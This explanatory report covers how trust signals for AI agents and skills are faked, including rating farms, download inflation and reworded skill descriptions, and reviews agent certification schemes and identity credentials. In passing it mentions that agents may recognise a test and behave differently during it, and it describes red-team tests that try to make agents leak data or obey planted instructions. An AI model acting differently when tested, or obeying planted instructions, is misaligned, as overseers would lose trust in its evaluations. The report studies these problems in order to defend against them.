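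The reviewers' behaviour supports some of the flags. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 accounts that wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of that blockchain's total. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing after that.

Coordinated ratings can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. When Xiong and colleagues removed flagged ratings from agents that also had unflagged ones, the agents' scores fell by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, rose by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and hardly changed on Base. The 20 accounts on BNB Smart Chain gave a score of 70 almost three quarters of the time, which looks more like an automated service grading every agent than like paid praise. Such a service's ratings could be honest, but the 20 accounts would still represent one opinion.

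TrustAgent's later *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured*, by a company that sells scores for agents, also grouped reviewers by who first funded them but flagged far fewer ratings. It flagged 8.8% of the ratings in a sample of 150 agents on Base, while Xiong and colleagues had flagged 92.6% of all ratings there. TrustAgent attributes the difference to its sample, which gave every agent the same chance of selection, whereas a few heavily rated agents dominate any count of all ratings. That can't be the whole reason, because Xiong and colleagues found flagged ratings on 96.2% of rated agents on Base. The two filters probably differ as well, and without a set of known fakes to test them on, it is hard to say which is more accurate.

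### How few accounts write the ratings

Counting how many ratings each account wrote doesn't require guessing who controls the account. TrustAgent counted 374,082 ratings on Base up to 28 July 2026. Of these, 62 accounts wrote 280,882, all about the same agent. No agent had more than 1,552 ratings in mid-May, so nearly all of the 280,882 arrived within eleven weeks, at about 3,700 a day. At the median fee from the earlier study, posting them would have cost about $760.

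A few accounts can write a large share of the ratings. In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) examined the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum and found that one account had written 645 of the agents' 980 ratings. By the start of December, ASPERN had counted 911,582 ratings across many blockchains. Ten accounts had written 34% of them, and 92% of rated agents had only one reviewer.

The rating totals are rough. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,705 ratings on BNB Smart Chain in August, fewer than the 29,444 that Xiong and colleagues found there in May. Reviewers can withdraw a rating but can't erase it, so the two studies must have used different counting methods.

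### Choosing whose ratings count

The ERC-8004 specification warns that fake ratings can distort an unfiltered average, so its averaging function works only if the caller lists which reviewers to include. Callers are meant to choose reviewers they trust or use an outside service to choose them. The attack with a rating of −155,000 therefore has no effect if the attacker isn't on the caller's list.

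It is hard to put together a list of trusted reviewers that covers enough agents. Suppose a café owner trusts five reviewers and wants an agent to hire a bookkeeping agent. Since 92% of rated agents have only one reviewer, the five have probably never rated most of the bookkeeping agents on offer, and those agents get no score. A longer list would help, but the owner has little to judge other reviewers by, because about 90% of reviewers on Base had rated only one agent in July.

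The owner can't rely on the registry to count only ratings from paying customers, because it doesn't check who paid. Reviewers may attach proof of payment or a link to the task, but at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had neither. On Base, 94% of reviewers had made no payment of the usual type during the study, and ratings that claimed a payment were flagged as often as those with no evidence. Sun and colleagues tested the registry software on their own computers with eight records, and it accepted all of them, although seven had missing or mismatched links to the work or the payment.

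Outside services can do some of this filtering. TrustAgent gives each group of reviewers with the same original funder a single vote. A cheat then needs many separate sources of money, and those are harder to arrange than many accounts. But honest strangers who used the same exchange may also share one vote, and the café owner now has to trust TrustAgent.

Another option is to ignore ratings and look at who pays whom. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with payments made through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online services automatically. Suppose the café's agent already pays a translation service, and other customers of that service also pay a bookkeeping agent. Anduin treats their payments as recommendations of the bookkeeping agent, and gives more weight to customers who have spent more at the translation service. As with the maximum-flow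 score, a fraudster's invented customers count for little unless they spend real money at a business the fraudster doesn't control.

The team tested Anduin on 66 million payments from March to August 2026. For 23.6% of buyers, its best version ranked first the provider they went on to use, compared with 3.7% for a simple count of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost about 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for manipulating a standard recommendation method that counts customers in common.

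These sums are still small. The average buyer in the data had spent about $37, so if the 813 were typical, an attack would cost around $7 per buyer. Anduin also measures where similar customers spend money, and those customers can be wrong about a provider, as the users of postmark-mcp were.

### Rewriting a skill to win searches

Skill publishers can rise in a ranking without faking a single rating, because they write the text that search tools and agents read.

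Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, took 100 popular skills from ClawHub, 20 in each of five categories such as email and tax. They added a short passage to each SKILL.md, about 1% of the average file's length, and changed nothing else. They then used a search method that scores how closely a skill's text matches the user's query. When this method used an OpenAI model, the altered skill scored higher than the original 86% of the time.

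The altered skills also reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56% when ranked against the 20 leading skills in their category. In such a small group, a skill would reach the top ten by chance about half the time and the top three about 15% of the time, so the top-three result is stronger evidence.

ClawHub also considers downloads, so Saha and colleagues simulated a ranking that did the same. Altered skills with a typical 579 downloads won 74% of comparisons. Altered versions of the 50 newest skills, starting with no downloads, won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the originals had gained downloads. The live site might give different results.

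The wording of a skill's description can affect whether an agent chooses it from search results. Saha and colleagues gave agents pairs of skills that did the same thing, one with its original description and the other with a reworded one. Across four models, the agents chose the reworded skill in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with the roughly 50% expected if wording made no difference. A rival could therefore copy Larkfield's invoice-filer, rewrite its description and win most direct comparisons without improving the skill. Real agents may also see other information, such as download counts, which could weaken the effect.

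Marketplaces could reduce this advantage by writing the descriptions themselves in a standard style. A language model could do this cheaply, although publishers would then try to influence its summaries. Agents could also try two similar skills on a harmless sample task before choosing, but this would take longer and mean running code from a publisher they may not trust.

### Bought stars and inflated downloads

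GitHub users can star a project to show they like it, and some sellers offer stars in bulk. Hao He and colleagues released the first large study of this trade in December 2024 and later extended it as *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*. They searched records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that had done almost nothing except star a project, and for groups of accounts that had starred the same projects at about the same time.

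Researchers found about six million suspected fake stars on more than 18,000 GitHub projects. Some of these stars may be genuine, since a real new user can also star one project and never return. But about 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from the site by early 2025, which suggests most of the suspicions were right.

The fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months and then became a burden on the project, so they are a poor investment for a company that wants lasting growth. But most of them promoted short-lived projects that spread malware or stole passwords, and a few weeks of attention may be enough for those projects.

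Download counts are usually easier to fake because anyone can download a public file repeatedly without an account. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly inflated the download count of a harmless test skill on ClawHub to more than 4,000, making it the site's most downloaded skill. Developers in seven countries then ran it.

Criminals have done the same on a much larger scale. *Reputation Radar #12* (2026), from the security company Reput.io, describes an npm operation that faked hundreds of millions of downloads to make its packages look trustworthy. Another company, JFrog, had tracked the operation for six months. The fake total doesn't show how many people installed the malware.

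Fake downloads also raise a skill's search ranking, but with diminishing returns. The formula that Saha and colleagues used for ClawHub adds 0.08 × log(1 + downloads) to a skill's score. If that is the natural logarithm, the first 579 downloads add 0.51 points, and increasing the total to 100,000 adds only another 0.41. Someone who wants only a better search position therefore has little reason to fake more than a few hundred downloads. A larger total is more useful for impressing people who look at the skill's page.

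A marketplace could count only one download per signed-in account. Each fake download would then require a separate account, which on ClawHub means a GitHub account above a minimum age. This would slow down a script, but some honest users would have to sign in for downloads they can now make anonymously.

### Which signals were costly to fake

| Signal | How a cheat can fake it | Cost to the cheat |
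|---|---|---|
| A skill's description | Rewrite it | Almost nothing |
| Downloads | Run a script | Almost nothing |
| A rating on ERC-8004 | Post it from a new account | $0.0027 to $0.055 |
| Proof of payment on ERC-8004 | Fill in the field | No more than an ordinary rating |
| Number of paying customers | Pay oneself from new accounts | Transaction fees |
| GitHub stars | Buy them | The seller's price, for less than two months' benefit |
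| Payments from customers with suppliers in common | Spend money at those suppliers | About 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, in simulations |

The last signal cost the most to fake because the cheat had to spend real money at businesses the buyer already used. It also shuts out some honest providers, since a new bookkeeping agent gets no score from Anduin until someone who shares a supplier with the café has paid for the agent's services. A café that has never paid for anything through x402 gets no recommendations.

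## Certification and who pays the auditor

Certification is a third party's statement that a product or organisation meets a written standard. A new bookkeeping agent has no ratings or payment history, but its owner can pay an outsider to examine and certify it. The certificate helps customers only if a bad agent would have failed the examination, and the company paying for the examination usually wants the agent to pass.

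### From a written standard to a mark

Suppose Larkfield wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI systems. The standard requires a company to assess the risks of its AI, make someone responsible for them and keep checking that its rules work. Larkfield hires a certification body, whose auditors read its documents and interview its staff. If they are satisfied, Larkfield can show customers a certificate, usually valid for three years with a shorter audit each year.

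An accreditor checks the certification body. The rules for bodies that audit AI management cover conflicts of interest and the auditors' knowledge of AI, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025). Accreditors also publish what each body may certify. For example, the *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) lists the standards for which UKAS, Britain's national accreditor, has approved the company AUVA Certification. Customers can check such a list before relying on a certificate.

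An auditor's approval for one standard doesn't extend to others. Three national accreditors have accredited BSI, the British standards body, for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI also audits for AIUC-1, a newer certificate for agents, but the company that owns AIUC-1 approves the auditors itself. A customer who recognises BSI's name might wrongly assume that a national accreditor oversees both kinds of audit.

### Procedures, products and tested agents

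*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) points out that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't cover how any particular agent behaves. An auditor doesn't have to test whether an agent would pay a forged bill, so Larkfield could follow excellent procedures and still run an agent that does.

*BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October BSI began offering checks on high-risk biometric systems and on the performance of language models. A product certificate covers what the company sells, but the risk also depends on how each customer sets the product up. A bookkeeping agent that can only read invoices is much safer than the same agent with permission to pay them.

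AIUC-1 involves attacking a named agent to see what it does. The table compares it with the other main schemes.

| Scheme | What is assessed | Who assesses it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's procedures for managing AI | An accredited certification body | Yearly |
| STAR for AI | A company's security and privacy controls | The company itself at the first level | Depends on the level |
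| AIUC-1 | A named agent and the company's controls | The scheme's owner and an approved auditor | Tests every three months, audit yearly |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system | Usually the company that makes it | Before sale and after a substantial change |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Nothing yet | Nobody | Never |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the most established of these. According to the accounting firm Sensiba, the American accreditor ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024. Anthropic announced its certification under the standard four months later.

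STAR for AI belongs to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that runs a public registry of companies and their security controls. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that listed companies could also display a mark for AIUC-1, which the alliance helped write. The announcement mentions no extra test, so a customer who sees the mark knows where to look up a certificate but does not have a second assessment of the agent.

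The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to put them through a conformity assessment. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the maker checks its own system, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Outside bodies are involved mainly in some biometric systems and in products that already needed them, such as many medical devices. A CE mark on a hiring agent would usually reflect only the maker's own check, and an ordinary bookkeeping agent wouldn't need one. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses.

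NIST, the US standards agency, started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues. The initiative's priorities are security testing, agent identity and getting agents to work together. It does not certify agents or vendors, so a vendor that advertises an agent as "NIST certified" under it is making a false claim.

### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched the AIUC-1 standard in July 2025. Its founders told Fortune (2025) that they wanted to combine a standard with insurance because an insurer sees where agents go wrong and can demand precautions.

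AIUC and the vendor first agree on which agent to assess. AIUC's team then looks for gaps and helps the vendor fix them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, which says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. Next, AIUC tries to make the agent leak data, use its tools unsafely, obey planted instructions or state falsehoods. An approved auditor reviews the vendor's policies and records. AIUC then issues a certificate that lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which is itself certified.

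The scheme has grown quickly this year. Schellman (2026) became its first approved auditor in February, and Sensiba (2026) gained full approval in November. Certificate holders include KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, and Fieldguide (2026), which makes software that auditors can use for AIUC-1 audits. BlackLine, which makes accounting software, joined them on 18 November (Bramwell, 2026).

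The voice-agent company ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its agents based on its AIUC-1 certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the tests included more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Even if none of 5,000 attacks succeeded, the true failure rate could still be 0.06%, or 600 successes per million similar attacks. Real attackers can also look for a method the tests left out.

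### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and received inflated ratings. The vendor also chooses its auditor and, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", has a lot of freedom over what to submit. For example, Larkfield could submit a cautious agent that answers questions about invoices and leave out the agent that pays them.

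AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. This is a better safeguard than most certifiers offer, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the security company Mindgard, says AIUC's stake comes from commissions paid by a partner insurer. A seller on commission loses income if the insurer stops offering cover, but until then it earns more by selling more policies. Insurance also gives AIUC no reason to prevent harms that the policy excludes.

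An auditor that helps a vendor fix its agent before testing it has another conflict of interest. International rules forbid bodies that certify management systems from advising the companies they certify. Schellman says that it only assesses and never advises, but under AIUC-1 the company that runs the attacks also helps with the repairs. Fixing faults benefits users, but the vendor may just learn to pass the test, for instance by blocking the exact attacks AIUC uses without fixing the weakness behind them.

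### When a seal attracts the wrong sites

TRUSTe's privacy seal is an older example of how badly this can go. TRUSTe sold the seal to websites and relied largely on what they told it about themselves. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared sites that had the seal with more than 500,000 others. It measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software downloaded programs from websites to check for spyware and signed up with new email addresses to count the spam that followed.

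SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites TRUSTe certified as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. This is likely because TRUSTe's process did little to keep dubious sites out, and those sites had more to gain from a seal than sites people already trusted.

The study doesn't show that the seal made any site worse. TRUSTe certified that sites followed a privacy policy, and a site could do that while sending plenty of spam. By contrast, sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was stricter about applicants, were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised, and the company agreed to pay $200,000.

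### Fast and cheap reports

A recent dispute raises similar questions about SOC 2, an accountant's report on a company's security controls that many business customers ask for. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that automates SOC 2 paperwork, of inventing evidence and writing the conclusions for auditors who signed without checking (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* reports that 493 of 494 leaked reports were essentially the same document, including the grammatical errors, with the company's name changed.

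Delve denies this, saying that independent auditors are responsible for their own opinions and that it only supplied standard templates (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). Templates could explain the shared wording and even the shared mistakes, but not why conclusions were allegedly ready before some customers had described their company. Attackers had poisoned the PyPI releases of LiteLLM, a Delve customer, that month. LiteLLM has since decided to recertify and is choosing independent auditors, according to Dholakia in *LiteLLM + Vanta*.

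US accounting firms must undergo peer review. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has told reviewers to watch for identical reports, sample sizes and tests in SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. But a new firm can advertise that it has enrolled in peer review before anyone has reviewed its work. Lema, which sells security software, warns in *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* that the people behind a bad firm could use this gap to start again under another name, much as a banned publisher can on ClawHub.

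This matters for agents because the two certificates now come as a package. In October the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). It would be hard to replace AIUC's attacks on the agent with a template, but easier to replace the review of policies and records.

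### An experiment with honest auditors

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who worked with the state's regulator to change this system for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

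In the changed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the old false reports. Plants under the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

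The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

### What an agent scheme could copy

All of these features would work for agents. A scheme could choose the auditor at random from an approved list, collect fees from vendors and pay the auditor the same whatever the result. A second laboratory could repeat a random fifth of the tests with new attacks. If a repeat costs as much as the original, this would add about 20% to the cost of testing. Retesting an agent should be easier than rechecking a chimney, whose smoke changes from day to day, because the vendor can keep an exact copy of the agent's prompt and settings. Preserving a hosted model would be harder if its maker replaced it before the second test.

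The law required Gujarat's factories to have an audit, but a vendor of AI agents that dislikes its assigned auditor can switch to an easier certificate. Someone the vendor depends on would therefore have to insist on the stricter one. A marketplace could give better placement only to agents certified by randomly assigned auditors, and a large customer could require that certification in its contracts.

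The pool also needs an independent manager. If AIUC ran it, auditors would no longer depend on vendors for repeat business, but AIUC would still earn more when more companies got certified. A non-profit that doesn't sell certificates or insurance would be a better choice, provided the vendors it oversees don't control its budget.

### When the agent changes after the test

Even an honest auditor's certificate may soon be out of date, because the developer can change the agent after the test. Suppose Larkfield changes its agent's model, prompt or tools every two weeks. It will release six new versions by the next quarterly test, and the auditor will test only the last, so customers will have used five versions that nobody outside Larkfield tested.

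One answer is to make certificate holders report changes. AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate* describes how this works in healthcare. An organisation must notify the certifier of relevant changes during the certificate's three years, and the certifier decides whether to audit again. The EU AI Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", although a certificate from an outside body can last up to four years for the listed uses. Reporting changes suits a hospital that opens a new ward every few years, but Larkfield would have to send a notice every fortnight and would have an obvious incentive to call each change minor.

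More frequent testing shortens the gap. AIUC-1's three-month cycle is much better than a yearly audit, and a scheme could run a smaller set of automatic tests on every release. Zeltser advises customers to ask which model versions and tools the tests covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Automatic tests would have to change regularly, or vendors would adjust their agents to pass them. Hsu and colleagues also warn that an agent may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

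A third approach is a certificate that expires when the agent changes. Hsu and colleagues propose one in a working draft for MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Their Agent Reliability Profile makes a narrow claim about one agent as one company has set it up, in four parts:

- how much the agent does without a person;
- the setting it works in;
- the actions it may and may not take;
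- the controls that contain it.

Larkfield might claim that its agent works reliably on small firms' supplier invoices. It would also say that the agent may read invoices and draft payments but never send money, has read-only access to the bank account, and needs a person's approval for anything that matters. The profile also lists the changes that cancel it, such as a new model or a more dangerous type of action. In the draft's worked examples, a profile lasts one month or until the first such change.

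The evidence behind each part can have one of three levels. At Level 1 the company only states the claim, at Level 2 it has tested the claim itself, and at Level 3 an independent assessor has run the tests. The profile's overall level is that of its weakest part:

```
overall level = min(autonomy, setting, actions, controls)
```

If an assessor has tested everything except the controls, which Larkfield only describes, the whole profile is Level 1. This prevents a company from advertising "independently tested" when an assessor has tested only the easy parts.

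The tests also cover the people who oversee the agent. If Larkfield's profile lists human approval, the assessor checks how long staff spend on each decision and how often they reject one. The assessor can also slip in harmless but incorrect proposals to see whether anyone notices. If staff approve everything within a second, the profile must describe the agent as more independent than Larkfield intended.

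The draft's weakness is that a profile can expire only after someone notices a change. Larkfield knows when it changes its own prompt, but it may not know when the operator of a remote MCP server changes the code behind the same list of tools, as the buyer of brightstack.net did in the earlier example. Strict rules also create a problem. If every new skill cancels the profile, an agent that installs skills as it needs them will almost never have a valid one, and customers may stop asking for profiles. A workable rule might let the agent add skills from a reviewed list without losing its profile.

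No company has yet shown that these profiles predict which agents will cause trouble. Hsu and colleagues list this as an open question, along with who should qualify as an independent assessor and who should check the assessors. For now, the most sensible approach seems to be to combine an automatic test for every release, a certificate that lapses after a major change, and a yearly audit of the company's procedures. The audit goes out of date more slowly than the test results because those procedures can include testing each new version before customers get it.

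### Do certificates favour large firms?

An audit costs about the same whether a company has ten customers or ten thousand. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports prices of roughly $5,000 to $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, and accountants worry about the quality of reports at the low end. At $5,000 each, certifying the 17,130 authors who had skills on ClawHub in March would cost about $86 million, mostly for skills that earn nothing. Large companies also help write the rules. AIUC-1's contributors include Google Cloud and Cisco, and more than 250 security leaders from large companies belong to its consortium. Even if they don't intend to disadvantage small rivals, the standard could end up assuming that every vendor has a legal department.

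One argument for a common certificate is that small firms suffer more without it. KPMG can rely on its reputation, while an unknown firm like Larkfield may have to answer a different security questionnaire from every large customer. If Larkfield has 30 such customers and each questionnaire takes 20 hours, a certificate that replaces them all saves 600 hours. The argument is convincing for a small company that sells to large ones. It doesn't apply to a student who publishes a free skill, and it fails if customers demand the certificate and still send the questionnaire.

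Sharing the cost would help more. Under the proposal by Hsu and colleagues, a platform for building agents can have its own profile for the limits it enforces, such as a block on sending money. Each agent built there inherits those limits and can get a cheap Level 1 profile of its own. A marketplace could do the same for skills by running all of them in a sandbox that an independent assessor has tested. It could pay for the assessment from its commissions, so the student would pay nothing. But a flaw in the sandbox would then expose every user at once, and the platform's profile would cover only what a skill can reach, not whether the student's skill gets the sums right.

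## Identity credentials for agents

A certificate for Larkfield's bookkeeping agent helps customers only if they can tell that the agent asking for their bank details is the one the auditor tested. Agents therefore need identification, but people mean different things by an agent's identity.

### What "the same agent" could mean

Suppose two of Larkfield's customers each have a copy of the agent running. Both copies use the same commercial model and prompt, but each can reach only its own customer's accounts. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running program and the authority someone has given it. A credential could identify any of these, or the person or firm behind the agent.

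| What the identity refers to | What could prove it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A hash of its files | Which of the many agents using the model this is |
| The configured agent | A hash of its prompt and settings | Which copy is running, and for whom |
| The running program | A short-lived certificate | What the program will do next |
| The authority it has | A signed grant from the customer | Whether the agent uses it as the customer intended |
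| The person or firm behind it | A company record or identity document | Which of the firm's agents is acting |

A hash of a model's files is little help in identifying the model when it runs on its developer's servers, because customers never receive the files. A model card, in which the developer describes the model's training and intended use, doesn't identify the model either, because nothing links the card to the model that answers.

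What a credential should identify depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to stop a faulty copy of an agent has to identify the running program, while a customer who wants a refund has to find the firm behind it. The agent has no legal standing of its own unless somebody forms a company around it. SpruceID, a digital identity company, suggests combining a lasting identity tied to the organisation with permissions that expire when a task ends.

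Many organisations don't yet make these distinctions. In figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If five agents share a key and one deletes a customer's records, nobody can tell from the log which one did it.

### Why behaviour is a poor fingerprint

An agent's behaviour is neither constant nor unique to it, unlike a human fingerprint, which stays the same for life and which no two people are known to share. The same model can answer the same question differently because word selection is partly random and earlier messages affect the answer. Larkfield could also change the agent's behaviour overnight by editing the prompt.

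The opposite problem, impersonation, is just as serious, because anyone who obtains Larkfield's prompt and uses the same model gets an agent that behaves much like Larkfield's.

Unusual behaviour is a useful warning. If a bookkeeping agent suddenly asks for every employee's salary, the customer should stop it, whoever it belongs to. But the behaviour doesn't show whether a stranger has replaced the agent or the real one has malfunctioned. Most proposals therefore identify agents by their private keys. If a thief copies a key, its owner can replace it.

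### One purchase, four signatures

Rosa owns a café and wants a coffee grinder for at most $400. She gives the task to her AI assistant, which passes the search and the purchase to a second agent, run by a company called Dealfinder. The shop has never dealt with Rosa or either agent. This example combines features of several proposals, and each party signs one statement:

```
1. CREDENTIAL     signed by Rosa's bank
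   says:          this public key belongs to a customer of ours

2. GRANT          signed by Rosa
   to:            the assistant's public key
   may:           buy one coffee grinder
   limit:         $400 in total
   expires:       Friday, 18:00
   may pass on:   to one other agent

3. HANDOVER       signed by the assistant
   to:            Dealfinder's public key
   may:           buy one coffee grinder
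   limit:         $350
   expires:       Thursday, 18:00
   may pass on:   no
   relies on:     hash of statement 2

4. ORDER          signed by Dealfinder's agent
   item:          one G2 coffee grinder, $329
   shop's number: 84c1f07e
   relies on:     hash of statement 3
```

Before it accepts the order, the shop's software makes these checks:

1. The shop trusts the bank, and the bank's signature is valid.
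2. The key named in each statement made the signature on the next one.
3. The handover allows no more than the grant did, and the order fits within the handover.
4. No statement has expired, and nobody has cancelled one.
5. The number in the order is the random one the shop has just sent, so nobody is replaying an old order.

If Dealfinder's agent tried to buy a $900 espresso machine, the third check would fail.

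### Where the chain can break

If Rosa gives the assistant her password, there is no chain, and the shop's records would show only that Rosa had logged in. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes sharing passwords with agents as a common pattern and warns that a business may then struggle to distinguish the agent from a person.

Theft is another risk. Many services accept a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. NIST notes that such tokens often sit unprotected in settings files and logs. Rosa's grant is safer because it names the assistant's key, so a thief would need the private key as well as the grant.

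The handover to Dealfinder is harder to support with current standards. OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password, handles a single handover well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a chain of them. An OAuth token can list the earlier agents, but under the rules for exchanging tokens that list is for information only. The shop would have to trust that the server issuing the token had checked the earlier handovers.

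The records can also lack the detail needed to investigate a mistake. *AI Agent Identity*, from the login software vendor Zitadel, points out that a token may name the user and the app but not the particular agent or the grant it acted under. If Dealfinder runs 10,000 agents under one app name, the shop can't tell which one placed the order.

Signed limits also don't cap total spending across shops. Suppose the assistant malfunctions and gives the same task to a rival of Dealfinder, again with a $350 limit. Each agent buys a $329 grinder from a different shop. Both chains pass every check, and Rosa has spent $658. Her grant allowed the assistant to involve only one other agent, but neither shop can detect the violation because neither can see the other's chain. Only a party that sees both payments, such as Rosa's bank, can enforce a limit on the total.

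Cancellation has a similar weakness. If Rosa finds a second-hand grinder on Wednesday and withdraws her grant, the old statements still look valid until the shop checks with whoever keeps the list of cancellations. Shorter expiry times reduce the risk but mean more renewals. If Rosa has to approve each one, she may start clicking "allow" without reading the requests, which NIST calls consent fatigue.

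### How the main proposals differ

*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024), one of the earliest proposals, would give each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID linked to information about it. An outsider could look up the instance's safety certifications, its incident record or whom to contact if it malfunctions, much as an investigator can look up an aircraft by its registration. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) objects that these IDs are voluntary and don't guarantee against impersonation. That is a fair criticism of the IDs as a security measure, but even an unprotected ID could help an investigator when nobody has tried to fake it.

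**OAuth delegation** is closer to Rosa's grant. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed adding two signed tokens to the one that already identifies a user. One describes the agent, and the other records what the user allows it to do. This is one of the easier proposals to adopt because websites could build on their existing login systems.

**SPIFFE** identifies running programs. When a program asks for an identity, a SPIFFE server checks facts such as which machine and container it is running in, then issues a short-lived certificate. The program doesn't have to store a password that someone could steal. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and documents for use with agents, and rated only the SPIFFE family ready for production. But SPIFFE is mainly meant for use inside organisations. A shop would first have to arrange to trust Dealfinder's SPIFFE server, and the certificate would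 contain nothing about Rosa's $400 limit.

**Decentralised identifiers** remove the need for a central registry of names. An agent's controller creates an identifier from a key pair and publishes it, often on a blockchain. Other parties can then issue verifiable credentials, which are signed claims about the identifier's holder. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) implements this approach so that one agent can check another before they work together. In tests on an Ethereum test network, delays stayed within seconds and fees below a dollar. Such fees are low for a firm with one long-lived agent but expensive for one that registers a new agent for every small task.

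KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) uses the same two building blocks. The identity company Vouched donated it to an industry group in March 2026, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). A company can use its existing login system at the first of three levels, then add decentralised identifiers, delegation credentials and cancellation at the second. In early demonstrations, agents bought goods while showing the merchant which agent was acting, who the buyer was and what the buyer had permitted.

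*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) would extend lasting identities to tools and skills. This could help after a bad purchase, since the fault may lie in a skill that Dealfinder's agent loaded rather than in the agent itself.

**Web Bot Auth** covers ordinary web traffic, where automated visitors have traditionally identified themselves with a line of text that anyone can fake. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes a public key on its own domain and its agent signs each request, so the website can check which operator sent it. The signature would show that Dealfinder's agent was visiting, but not that Rosa had sent it.

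**Payment networks** have the most direct interest in spending limits. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses similar signed requests with keys that Visa has registered. Each request indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an approved agent a substitute card number that the network can restrict to that agent. Because a network sees every payment made with a card, it could have stopped the purchase of Rosa's second grinder.

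| Proposal | Issuer | Holder | Checker | How far it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | The company running the system | Each instance | Anyone dealing with it | Research proposal |
| OAuth delegation | The user and a login provider | The agent | A website or service | OAuth is widespread; the extra tokens are a research proposal |
| SPIFFE | An organisation's own server | A running program | Other programs that trust the server | In production |
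| AgentDID | Any issuer the checker accepts | The agent | Another agent | Prototype on a test network |
| KYA-OS | Any issuer the checker accepts | The agent | A merchant or service | In development, with demonstrations |
| Web Bot Auth | The operator, through its domain | The agent's browser | A website or its security provider | ChatGPT's agent began signing requests in 2025 |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | The payment network | An approved agent | The merchant, network and bank | Live purchases by the end of 2025 |

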